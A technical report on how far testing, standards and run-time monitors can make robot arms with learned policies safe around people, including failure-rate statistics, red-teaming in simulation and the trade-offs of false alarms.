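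A barrier function of this kind suits robots with learned policies because it can sit between the policy and the motors, but its protection is only as good as its measurements of the person. By altering the robot's movements, it can also take the policy into unfamiliar states, as in the earlier test with π0.5, where the robot avoided the obstacle and then failed its task. Such a failure is usually acceptable, provided the constraint keeps working in those states.

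### Dropped loads

Keeping the arm away from people doesn't always keep its load away from them. If the arm lets go of a box 1.5 m above the floor while moving at 1 m/s, the box falls for about 0.55 seconds and lands about 0.55 m further along, or about 1.1 m at 2 m/s. Someone who stays outside the separation distance for that speed will probably be clear of the first impact, although the box could bounce or burst. The speed limit also caps how far the arm can throw something.

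A dropped load is more dangerous when the arm has already stopped, because speed and separation monitoring lets people approach a stationary robot. The robot may be holding a 20 kg box at head height, and if the gripper loses suction, the box hits the floor at about 5.4 m/s. Under power and force limiting, people may stand beside the arm all day, so a dropped box can land on them at any time.

A learned policy often chooses where the robot grips, which can make a drop more likely. Holding a box near one edge may be good enough during normal movement, but a protective stop from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds adds a sideways pull of about a third of the box's weight. A stop meant to protect a worker's hand could then make the robot drop the box on their foot.

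Again, the remedies do not depend on the policy. The 2025 edition expands the requirements for grippers, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Part 1 now requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* treats a loss of vacuum or hydraulic pressure as a failure that must not endanger anyone nearby. A pressure sensor in the gripper could also block a lift if the suction is too weak.

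Some hazards remain after the arm has finished. A policy that stacks boxes badly may leave a pallet that topples ten minutes later, when a worker comes to collect it and the arm is idle. Scanners around the arm can't prevent that, so someone has to list unstable stacks as a hazard and add a check for them. Part 2 also doesn't cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal or acids, according to ISO's description of the standard (ISO, 2025).

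### People inside the guards

A fence protects people only while they are outside it. Technicians go in to clear jams, repair grippers and adjust the robot, and some fatal accidents have happened inside robot cells. Opening the gate stops the arm, but a technician inside may be hidden behind a pallet when a colleague closes the gate and presses start. The 2025 edition therefore includes start and restart interlocks, which prevent the robot from starting again until someone deliberately resets it.

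When a technician needs to stand beside the arm while it moves, manual mode limits its speed to 250 mm/s and the technician holds a three-position switch. The arm moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so letting go or clenching the hand in fright stops it. If the technician takes half a second to react, the arm travels 12.5 cm before it begins to stop, compared with 50 cm at 1 m/s.

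This procedure suits programmed robots better than learned ones. A technician can run a fixed program slowly, check its path and be fairly confident that the arm will follow the same path at full speed. A learned policy has no fixed path to check. A slow run shows what the policy did with that box in that light, and the policy may respond differently when the arm moves fast. Part 2 also has an optional high-speed manual mode for checking programs, but even a full-speed run covers only the situations that occur during the check.

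Robots with learned policies may also bring more people into the cell, because someone has to record demonstrations and watch trials of new policies. Steering the arm remotely from outside the fence avoids much of the risk to them. A company that has people train the arm at close range needs specific safeguards for that task, because the guards for normal production may not be enough.

### Robots that fall when the power stops

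Cutting the power makes a fixed arm safe because its base is bolted down and its brakes hold the joints. A robot that balances on two legs may fall over if its power is cut. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a draft numbered ISO/CD 25785-1, defines these robots partly as machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft covers robots that balance on legs or wheels in workplaces closed to the public.

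If a robot 1.7 m tall fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, and it could strike anyone within about 1.7 m, or further with its arms stretched out. A real robot would bend and might slow its own fall. Even so, an emergency stop that would protect someone from a fixed arm could injure someone near this robot by making it fall.

Engineers could instead keep the power on and have the robot stop walking, crouch or sit down. The stop would then depend on the software that keeps the robot balanced, which may be a neural network. To claim level d for such a stop, the manufacturer would have to show that the balancing system has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours. A fence or a wide empty zone would be simpler, but it would remove much of the reason for building a robot that can walk among people.

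The standards for walking robots are still incomplete. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing robots, according to a proposal for the new standard from BSI, the British standards body. A copy of the proposal from the MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, adds that such robots are already in use. The new standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and ISO plans a separate second part on integrating these robots into workplaces. DIN, the German standards institute, reports that work on a European version began in January 2026. Until these standards are finished, a factory that puts walking robots near people has to rely more on its own risk assessment.

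### Learned perception as the safety system

A simple scanner's weakness is that it stops the arm for anything. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* notes that other robots and automated vehicles also have to enter a robot's workspace. A system that could tell these machines from people would avoid many stops, and neural networks are good at this. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses deep learning to locate people and set the highest permitted robot speed.

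If the network can only add stops to those the scanner triggers, its mistakes can delay work, and the scanner protects people as before. But if the network can cancel a stop when it classifies the object as a forklift, mistaking a person for a forklift even once can remove that protection.

Suppose the network mistakenly cancels the stop in one reach-in out of 1,000. With 4.6 potential contacts a year, that would cause about 0.0046 contacts a year, roughly the same as a level d stop at its worst permitted rate. One in 1,000 is a modest error rate for a good detector on ordinary images. But the calculation assumes that the detector's errors are unrelated to the policy's. If low sun or a half-hidden arm confuses both networks, they will tend to fail together, and the contact rate could be much higher.

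The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that models trained on common data can overlook "extreme, but critical, conditions". To reduce shared failures, it recommends diversity between systems that back each other up, such as different teams, training data or sensors. A person detector trained on the policy's curated recordings would be a poor backup by this criterion, since those recordings may contain no people.

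TR 5469 also offers a scheme for judging such uses. It assigns a usage level according to how close the AI is to the safety function:

- At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system.
- At level B, developers use AI only while building that system.
- At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- At level D, separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function.

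The report then sorts the AI itself into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, the report lists no known methods that reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

An arm behind a fence with an interlocked gate fits level D closely, and at that level existing methods apply whatever the class of the AI. An unfenced arm is harder to classify. It may belong in level C, which the report illustrates with an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, because a policy that drops more boxes will bring more people into the scanner's field. The scheme allows an AI system to keep learning at work only at level D, so a company that wants its arm to keep learning on site has a good reason to keep the fence.

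Commercial products may blur these categories. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), a press release, advertises a fenceless arm with "Physical AI" and safety functions certified to level d. It attributes detection of nearby objects to built-in range sensing, so the "Physical AI" label doesn't establish that a neural network triggers the stop. The arm has a stated top speed of 10 m/s and reach of 0.9 m. If it took 0.1 seconds to react at that speed, it would travel 1 m before it began to brake, more than its reach. It would have to react faster or slow down well before anyone came close, and according to the release, it adjusts its speed automatically.

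TR 5469 is guidance and sets no mandatory requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists requirements as the subject of its first part. The second part will give guidance and the third examples. Committee voting on a draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance part covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions around an AI system. Manufacturers that want a neural network to decide when the robot arm stops must also satisfy the law on safety components, which has its own approval rules.

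## Can data and testing cover rare events in advance?

A manufacturer could rely less on scanners and fences if it could show, before selling the palletising arm, that the policy itself copes with rare events. Some robot developers expect larger and more varied training data to make this possible. Recent results partly support them, as policies trained this way cope much better with unfamiliar rooms and objects. But showing that a policy almost never makes a dangerous movement is harder, and takes far more testing than the published results include.

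### The case for more data

Physical Intelligence, the US company behind π0 and π0.5, no longer trains only on good demonstrations. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model also trained on failed attempts, runs in which earlier policies controlled the robot, and videos of people. To keep the bad examples from making the policy worse, the researchers labelled recordings with their speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. The network learned which movements go with which labels, so a user can ask for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. Performance fell when the researchers left out either these labels or the recordings of autonomous test runs.

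A company using this method could keep a recording in which the arm pauses for a person's hand and label it "slow". That would fix part of the problem with curated data, but perhaps not all of it, because a policy asked for speed may copy the fast recordings, which contain no pauses. A "person nearby" label would probably work better, but someone would have to think of adding it.

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The model followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the company's earlier models. It also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had never recorded laundry folding on them. The company's web post *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model folded shirts successfully as often as experienced operators who were steering those arms through the task for the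 first time.

Another test is closer to the failures described earlier, in which arms repeated familiar movements whatever the instruction. In the training data, the robot always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues asked it to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin, and π0.7 did far better than the earlier models. This is evidence that broader training can weaken a habit the robot would otherwise learn from the data.

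A second company, Generalist AI, argues that results improve predictably with more data and computing power, and it presented its GEN-0 model as a proof of concept, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, was first trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical interaction and needs about one hour of robot data per new task, according to Remix Reality's *GEN-1 Foundation Model Boosts Robot Reliability and Speed* (2026). The company says that success averaged 19% on tasks trained without that earlier training.

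Academic results support this. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a model with extra pre-training that scored 82.5% on long tasks with changed objects and longer sequences, compared with 47.5% for a similar model without it. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced every object with a kind the robot had not seen, such as a toy chicken. They ran only ten attempts per task, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

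### What these results leave untested

Tests in unfamiliar kitchens vary ordinary things, such as the lighting and the position of the cupboards, but nobody puts a hand in front of the arm halfway through a movement. Like the earlier benchmarks, these tests also measure how much of a task the robot completes. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), a study of leading models in simulated open-world settings, reports many mistakes that the usual ways of scoring often leave out.

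It can also be hard to tell how much a test differs from the training data. When Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts, and did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching. The company had not recorded that task, but after a long search its staff found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related material in a public dataset. If developers have to search that hard for related examples, they will also have trouble being sure which situations are missing from their data.

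Ashwin Balakrishna, a research scientist at the company, told TechCrunch (in an article republished by BusinessGhana) that he used to be able to guess what a model could do from its data. He said that in the past few months he had been "genuinely surprised" for the first time. He meant this as good news, but a developer who can no longer predict a model's successes may not be able to predict its failures either.

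Success rates on unfamiliar tasks also remain low for some good models. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5 completed about 24% of attempts on tasks outside its training, while its success rate on tasks it had trained for ranged from 0% to 100%. The best method in *Beyond Which* (2026) averaged 76% over four familiar tasks with real robots and 55% on the hardest, which involved inserting an object.

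### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose the manufacturer wanted the policy to replace the scanner at performance level d. It would have to show that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Setting the probability of no failures in a test of length n to 0.05 gives a failure rate of λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures. If the true rate were higher, a test of that length would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time.

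By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once per million hours takes more than 3 million hours of testing without a failure. One robot running day and night would need 342 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days. If failures occur during the test, it has to run longer.

| Failures seen | Upper bound on hourly rate | Hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
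| 0 | 3.00/n | 3.00 million | 125 days |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4.74 million | 198 days |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6.30 million | 262 days |

The test is also hard to pass. A robot that averaged one failure per million hours would have only a 5% chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure. One that failed a tenth as often would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A manufacturer would need a policy with a failure rate well below the limit before the test was worth starting.

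Published robot tests are much shorter. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) ran seven models through more than 800 attempts on real robots in about 20 hours, which allowed only one attempt per model at each variation of a task. That is a substantial test by the field's standards, but 3 million hours is 150,000 times as long.

The same arithmetic applies to attempts instead of hours. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 attempts without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses an exact version that also works when some attempts fail, and approves a policy only if the upper bound is below a limit set for the policy's intended use.

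The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) reports Generalist's claim of 99% average success on selected tasks. The article, which Hernández Dalas (2026) reposted, also lists the company's longest runs without human intervention, in which robots packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, folded 200 boxes and folded 86 T-shirts. The upper bounds on the failure rate from these runs are about 0.17% per block, 1.5% per box and 3.4% per shirt.

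Elite Robots (2026), which worked with Generalist on the project, advertises the block and box runs as "industrial-grade reliability". But 1,800 cycles is less than one day's work for the palletising arm, and at a 99% success rate the arm would fail about 19 cycles a day. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) reports that Generalist accepts that some tasks fall short of 99% and that some industrial uses need a higher rate. The bounds also assume that Generalist fixed the length of each run in advance. If it tried several times and published the longest streak, the true failure rates could be higher.

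### Conditions and changes to the policy

The 3/n figure applies only to the conditions tested. A fleet of 1,000 arms that started on 1 April would reach 3 million hours in early August without having worked under a low winter sun. If all the arms stood behind fences, the test would include no cases of people reaching in. *Physical AI* also warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, the people running them or one continuous session. A thousand arms in identical warehouses may therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

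Developers can also tune a system to pass a test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers this case for testing without failures, which it describes as well established and common in mechanical and electrical engineering. For example, a policy trained on recordings from the test site would do well there but might do worse elsewhere.

The count also restarts when the policy changes. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the network, so it can alter movements in situations unrelated to the new data. If the manufacturer retrained once a month, even 1,000 robots could collect only 720,000 hours on each version, enough to show at best that the failure rate is below about four per million hours. Hours from earlier versions are still some evidence after a small change, but the formula can't be used to decide how much weight to give them.

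This creates a problem for learning from deployment, which developers regard as one of the best ways to close the gap. Physical Intelligence has used robots' own runs to improve both success rates and speed, but each such improvement produces a policy without a test record. The company says its new programme lets outside customers upload data, fine-tune a model and run it on their own robots, so each customer may end up with a policy that nobody else has tested.

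Learning from deployment could still help a lot with reach-ins, because working arms encounter many more of them than demonstrators record. But the arms would already have to be in use, with a scanner protecting the people nearby. If the training rewarded only speed and finished pallets, it might also teach the policy to move quickly past a person's hand.

### Searching for failures in simulation

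Random testing is slow because most runs go well and reveal little new. A targeted search uses earlier results to choose the next runs, so it can find weak points with far fewer of them. However, it does not measure how often the robot would fail at work, because it deliberately picks difficult conditions.

*ROBOGATE*, released in March 2026 by Azuki Kim of the company AgentAI, tests simulated robot arms in two stages. The first stage ran 20,000 pick-and-place attempts on two arms, spread evenly over conditions such as the object's weight, its surface friction and the number of obstacles. The second ran another 10,000 on one of the arms, under conditions where it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Results there are hardest to predict, so each run adds the most information. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

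For that arm, the result was a formula for the friction at which success falls to 50%, where m is the object's mass in kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

An object of 0.1 kg needs a friction coefficient of 0.43, and one of 1 kg needs 0.82. (The paper gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which doesn't match its formula.) An engineer could turn these requirements into a rule about which objects the arm may handle. The extra runs improved the prediction of failures only modestly, from 0.754 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

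The search tested a fixed program rather than a learned policy. It is better suited to finding common failures than rare ones because it looks for conditions under which the robot fails about half the time. A policy that works 99.9% of the time but fails under one narrow combination of conditions would look safe in the first stage, so the second stage would not test that combination. Dividing each of the five continuous conditions into ten bands gives 100,000 combinations, but each arm had only 10,000 runs in that stage.

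### One model in two simulators

Kim also tested seven vision-language-action models on 68 simulated industrial scenarios, 20 with normal conditions and the rest with complications such as poor light, clutter or heavy objects. The fixed program succeeded in all 68, while every learned model failed them all. One of the models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on a group of LIBERO tasks after further training on them. The same trained network scored 0 out of 68 in the new simulator, missing its grasp every time. Another model, SmolVLA, collided with something in 66 runs.

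This is good evidence that a high score in one simulator does not carry over to another, but much weaker evidence about a real factory, which matches neither simulator. GR00T had learned from images rendered by one simulator, and the second renders light and shadow differently, calculates contact differently, and uses other objects and camera positions. The models failed even under normal conditions, which suggests a general mismatch rather than a weakness with rare events.

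Some of the mismatch could also come from the test itself. Kim's software had to convert each model's output into commands for the simulated arm, and an error of scale in that conversion could make every grasp fail. Kim argues that the fixed program's perfect score rules out a faulty set-up, but such a program normally works from the object's known position, so it would not reveal a problem between the camera images and the network.

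Other results suggest that GR00T N1.6 can work on a physical robot. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026) compared it on four real tasks with a model that succeeded in 83% to 93% of attempts. GR00T N1.6 scored 23 to 27 points lower, at roughly 57% to 70%, which is too low for a warehouse but well above zero. The better model also did worse on real tasks than on the LIBERO benchmark, where it had scored 98.0%. Kim plans to check his map with 500 trials on a real arm, which would be more informative about factories than a third simulator.

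### Checking predictions on physical robots

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developers can fix weaknesses in advance. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes in an object's shape that would make a robot fail. Their software moves a few points on a digital model of the object, simulates the robot's attempts to handle it, keeps the shapes the robot handles worst and varies those again. The researchers then 3D-printed some of these shapes and tested them with real robot arms.

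A policy that inserted the original plug in 90% of attempts succeeded in 22.5% with one altered plug and 55% with another, in 40 attempts each. Small changes to a mustard bottle cut a different policy's success rate from 80% to 30%, and small changes to a screwdriver cut it from 90% to 35%. So the weaknesses found in simulation were real, at least for these objects. The researchers caution that this may not hold for every task.

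The researchers then trained the insertion policy further in simulation on each bad shape. On the real arm, success rates recovered to 90% and 82.5%. They report no loss on the original plug, but one retrained policy scored 87.5% on it in simulation, down from 96%. This is a small example of why a manufacturer has to repeat old tests after fixing a fault.

In *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to predict a robot's failures without running it in the new conditions. They used image-editing software to change the lighting, recolour the table or add a person in ordinary camera images. They then measured how far each edited image was from the training images in the policy's internal representation. The predicted failure rate was the share of edited images beyond a threshold distance.

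Researchers checked the predictions by running two policies on a real arm under 12 changed conditions, in more than 500 trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second, which is about as precise as 20 trials per condition allow. The method correctly identified the worst problem for the first policy, a change in table height, which cut its success from about 65% to about 10%. A person standing near the table made almost no difference. Many engineers would have guessed the opposite, since the policy had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied positions.

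The result about the person covers only someone standing near the table at the start of a run, who does not block the arm. The method looks only at the first image of each run, so it can't predict what happens when a hand appears halfway through. It also misses changes that a camera cannot see, such as a box that is heavier than it looks.

Majumdar and colleagues then recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. After retraining, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and two to five times as often under other lighting and backgrounds for which they had recorded nothing. This supports the developers' claim that data can close gaps, and suggests that a few hours of the right data can greatly improve a policy if someone first looks for what is missing.

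### What a careful manufacturer could find before sale

Staged tests avoid much of the 3-million-hour problem because the manufacturer doesn't have to wait for a box to fall. At the rate assumed for the palletising arm, 3 million hours, or 342 years, would contain 36,000 reach-ins. A machine could stage that many in 25 days by pushing a dummy hand into the arm's path once a minute. If the arm never hit the hand, the manufacturer could claim the same upper bound for reach-ins as after 342 years of waiting, as long as the staged reach-ins resembled real ones.

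The table shows how many staged trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| How often the policy fails when someone reaches in | Trials needed | Time on one arm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 12,000 | about 36,000 | 25 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

Random trials would probably reveal the low-sun failure, the 1 in 2,000 case, within 100 hours if the light in the test hall varied as it does in a real warehouse. A tester who suspected glare could find it much faster. If the policy failed for one in ten lamp directions, 29 trials with randomly chosen directions would have a 95% chance of revealing the failure.

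A careful manufacturer could have tested before sale whether its arm fails to react to hands, whether a moved camera or a different conveyor height disrupts it, and whether it recovers after dropping a box. These tests need a dummy, a lamp, some awkward boxes and a few weeks. Searches in simulation could suggest which conditions to test, but trials on the real arm would have to confirm the results.

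The manufacturer could not have ruled out every dangerous movement. The staged trials cover only the events that someone thought to stage, with dummies that may not look or move like people. Almost any test a company could afford would miss a fault that appears once in a million reach-ins. The manufacturer would also need to repeat the trials after each retraining, and running all 36,000 on ten arms would take two and a half days.

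## Can a robot recognise an unfamiliar situation in time?

Tests before sale can't cover everything, so the palletising arm will encounter some unfamiliar situations at work. If software could detect them and stop the arm soon enough, a court might expect a careful manufacturer to install it. Researchers have built many such run-time monitors, and the better ones catch most failures in published tests. But they also raise many false alarms, and few of the tests show whether an alarm would come early enough to protect someone's hand.

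### What a monitor measures

A monitor usually reduces its measurements to one score, which should stay low in normal work and rise when something goes wrong. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to *Progress Probes P²* (2026), an ideal monitor gives few false alarms on successful runs and early alarms on failing ones.

The score can be a distance from familiar images. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) recorded 3,700 camera images of a robot arm working normally. A neural network turned each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers stored. While the robot works, the monitor converts each new image in the same way and finds the closest stored list. If the distance to that list is too large, the monitor raises an alarm.

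*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks instead. One has random connections that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on images from successful runs. The second network copies well on similar images and poorly on different ones, so the gap between the two outputs indicates how unfamiliar an image is.

Distance from the training data is a poor alarm on its own, because a policy can handle many new situations. One existing distance method that Römer and colleagues tested caught 99% of failures but also raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs. Their own monitor measures distance in the policy's internal encoding of the image, which leaves out details that don't matter for the task but could also leave out too much. If nothing in the training data required the policy to encode hands, it may encode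 an image with a hand in it much like one without.

Another sign of trouble is disagreement among the movements a policy proposes. Many recent policies can propose a different movement each time they process the same image, so a monitor can ask for, say, 32 proposals at once and compare them. Their spread is a misleading measure, because a policy that has learned two good routes round a post will propose both. Römer and colleagues therefore divide the space around the gripper into cells and calculate the entropy of the proposals:

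E = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of proposals that fall in a given cell. If half of the 32 proposals land in one cell on the left and half in one on the right, E is 1. If they scatter evenly over 16 cells, E is 4, which suggests the policy has no clear plan. The monitor sums the entropy over all steps of an action chunk.

Agia's monitor, Sentinel, compares the movements that a policy proposes now with those it proposed a moment ago for the same period. It can do this because successive action chunks overlap. Large differences suggest that the policy is switching between plans.

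Measuring disagreement among a policy's proposed actions can't detect a policy that is consistently wrong. When the arm in *LIBERO-PRO* reached for a bottle that was no longer there, its proposals probably agreed closely. In Agia's simulated tests, the comparison over time caught only 44% of failures when the policy mostly made steady but useless movements. Sentinel therefore also uses a general vision-language model to check video of the robot for progress on the task.

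The remaining approach is to train a classifier on failures. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) train a small network that uses the policy's internal signals to estimate, at each step, the risk that the run will fail. They label recorded runs as successes or failures and add runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects on the table or a reworded instruction.

A classifier may learn to spot particular failures well, but it needs recordings of those failures first. Römer and colleagues use no failure data, because collecting it can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and nobody can list every way a robot might fail. For reach-ins, a manufacturer could record failures during its staged trials with a dummy hand.

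### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

The monitors FIPER (Römer and colleagues), Sentinel and SAFECAST all set their thresholds by conformal calibration. In the simplest form of this method, engineers list the monitor's highest score from each of a set of successful runs and set the threshold near the top of that list.

Suppose the palletising arm completes 99 ordinary cycles, and the engineers set the threshold at the highest of the 99 scores. If the next cycle is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest and triggering a false alarm. This holds however the scores are distributed. In general, M calibration runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(M + 1). Agia and Römer and colleagues had 10 calibration runs for each task on a real robot, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was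 about 9%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms and sets no minimum share of dangerous events that the monitor will catch. Agia, Römer and their colleagues accept that guaranteeing such a minimum would require examples of failures. A monitor could keep false alarms to 1% for years and never raise an alarm when a person's hand is in danger.

The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. If engineers calibrate the arm in June, low sun through the loading door in December could raise the scores of ordinary cycles and stop the arm repeatedly. Rare events violate the assumption almost by definition, because the calibration runs contain few or none of them.

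Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the two versions of their monitor that came with a guarantee raised alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs. They explain that many of the test runs had altered conditions. They had also used the same recordings to train and calibrate the monitor, which, strictly speaking, invalidates the proof behind the guarantee.

Rajaprakash and colleagues calibrate on altered runs as well as normal ones, which should make the threshold more realistic. They acknowledge that this doesn't restore the formal guarantee and that the monitor may do worse under changes they left out. A larger collection that also included different lighting and table textures generally gave worse results than extra objects and reworded instructions alone.

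### Detection rates and false alarms

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, in which an arm folded a rope into a pretzel shape and a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. One version of the monitor raised an alarm only when both the distance and the disagreement were too high, and the other did so when either was. The results table gives averages over all five tasks. Its last column shows the average time to an alarm in failing runs, as a share of the longest permitted run.

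| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant, guaranteed | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Varies during the run, guaranteed | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both | Varies during the run, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either | Varies during the run, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 2% |

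The researchers prefer the third row. The last row catches every failure, but it does so by raising an alarm in almost every run. The researchers also chose the settings that scored best on these same tasks, so results on a new task would probably be somewhat worse.

On the real robots, the preferred version caught every failure. It raised false alarms in 30% of successful runs with the rope and 7% with the chair. Each task had only 20 test runs, and the chair runs came from Agia's recordings. Agia reports that Sentinel caught all 10 chair failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, but with so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

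*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors that use the internal signals of the π0.5 policy on a real robot. In a task at a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. In a task with two cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures. It caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those four ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

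SAFECAST's results are harder to apply to daily use. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a real Franka arm with two policies, π0 and π0-FAST, under conditions that included new objects, clutter and different lighting. They report the average, over many thresholds, of F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

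| Monitor | F1 with π0, real arm | F1 with π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE, the earlier method | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE with both policies, but with π0, raising an alarm in every run scored higher than either method. This is partly an artefact of the measure, because about 58% of the π0 test runs failed, so a constant alarm was right more often than not. At a strict setting meant to keep false alarms low, SAFECAST's F1 with π0 was only 0.30, so it missed most of the failures.

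### Nineteen false alarms a day

In these experiments, the researchers arranged for a large share of runs to fail. At the pallet, the event of interest happens once in 10,000 cycles, so an alarm from the same detector is less likely to be correct.

Suppose the arm had a monitor much better than those above, which caught 95% of reach-ins and gave a false alarm in 1% of ordinary cycles. At 1,920 cycles a day, it would give about 19 false alarms a day. Someone reaches in 0.192 times a day on average, so it would give about 0.18 true alarms a day, or one every five and a half days. There would be about 105 false alarms for every true one. As a formula, with r for the rate of reach-ins, d for the share caught and f for the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is true is

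P(reach-in | alarm) = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9%

Over a year, the monitor would give about 5,760 false alarms and 55 true ones, and would miss about three reach-ins. The next table repeats the calculation for two of the published results and for a hypothetical monitor that gives one false alarm per 10,000 cycles.

| Monitor | Events caught | False alarms per cycle | False alarms a day | False alarms per true one |
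|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 95% | 1% | 19 | 105 |
| Agia, chair task | 100% | 10% | 192 | 1,000 |
| Römer and colleagues, average | 91% | 35% | 672 | 3,800 |
| Hypothetical | 95% | 0.01% | 0.2 | 1 |

The two published rows probably overstate false alarms, because many successful runs in those tests were under altered conditions, while most warehouse cycles are ordinary. They may also overstate how many events the monitors would catch, since neither study tested reaching hands. Still, for even half the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to be about as rare as reach-ins, and none of these monitors comes close to that.

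### What people do with the alarms

If the arm stops at every alarm and a worker takes two minutes to check it, 19 alarms a day stop the arm for 38 minutes. After a hundred checks that found nothing, the worker will probably start to press restart without looking. A shift supervisor under pressure may switch the monitor off or raise its threshold, which reduces false alarms but also lets more real events go undetected.

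The checks also create a danger, because they would send workers to the robot about a hundred times as often. Fallen boxes bring someone to the pallet about 58 times a year, and false alarms would add 5,760 visits. Each visit should be safe if the arm stays stopped until the worker has left.

Römer and colleagues think the right balance between early warnings and false alarms depends on the work. On an assembly line shared with people, early warnings may be worth extra false alarms. In logistics, they argue, a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every false alarm, so a slower monitor that raises fewer of them may be better. That makes sense for badly stacked boxes, but the same warehouse arm can also hit someone. A manufacturer may need one threshold for slowing the arm and a higher one for calling a person.

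False alarms are much less disruptive when the response is automatic. If the arm paused for five seconds at each alarm and then carried on, 19 false alarms a day would stop it for about a minute and a half in total, and 672 would stop it for under an hour. But deciding what the arm should do after the pause is difficult.

Santhanam and colleagues tested three responses in sequence. The robot first pauses for 4 to 5 seconds. If the monitor still flags the scene as abnormal, the arm moves about 2 cm in a random direction, in case a slightly different view helps. If that fails, the arm returns to a starting position that has led to success before and tries again.

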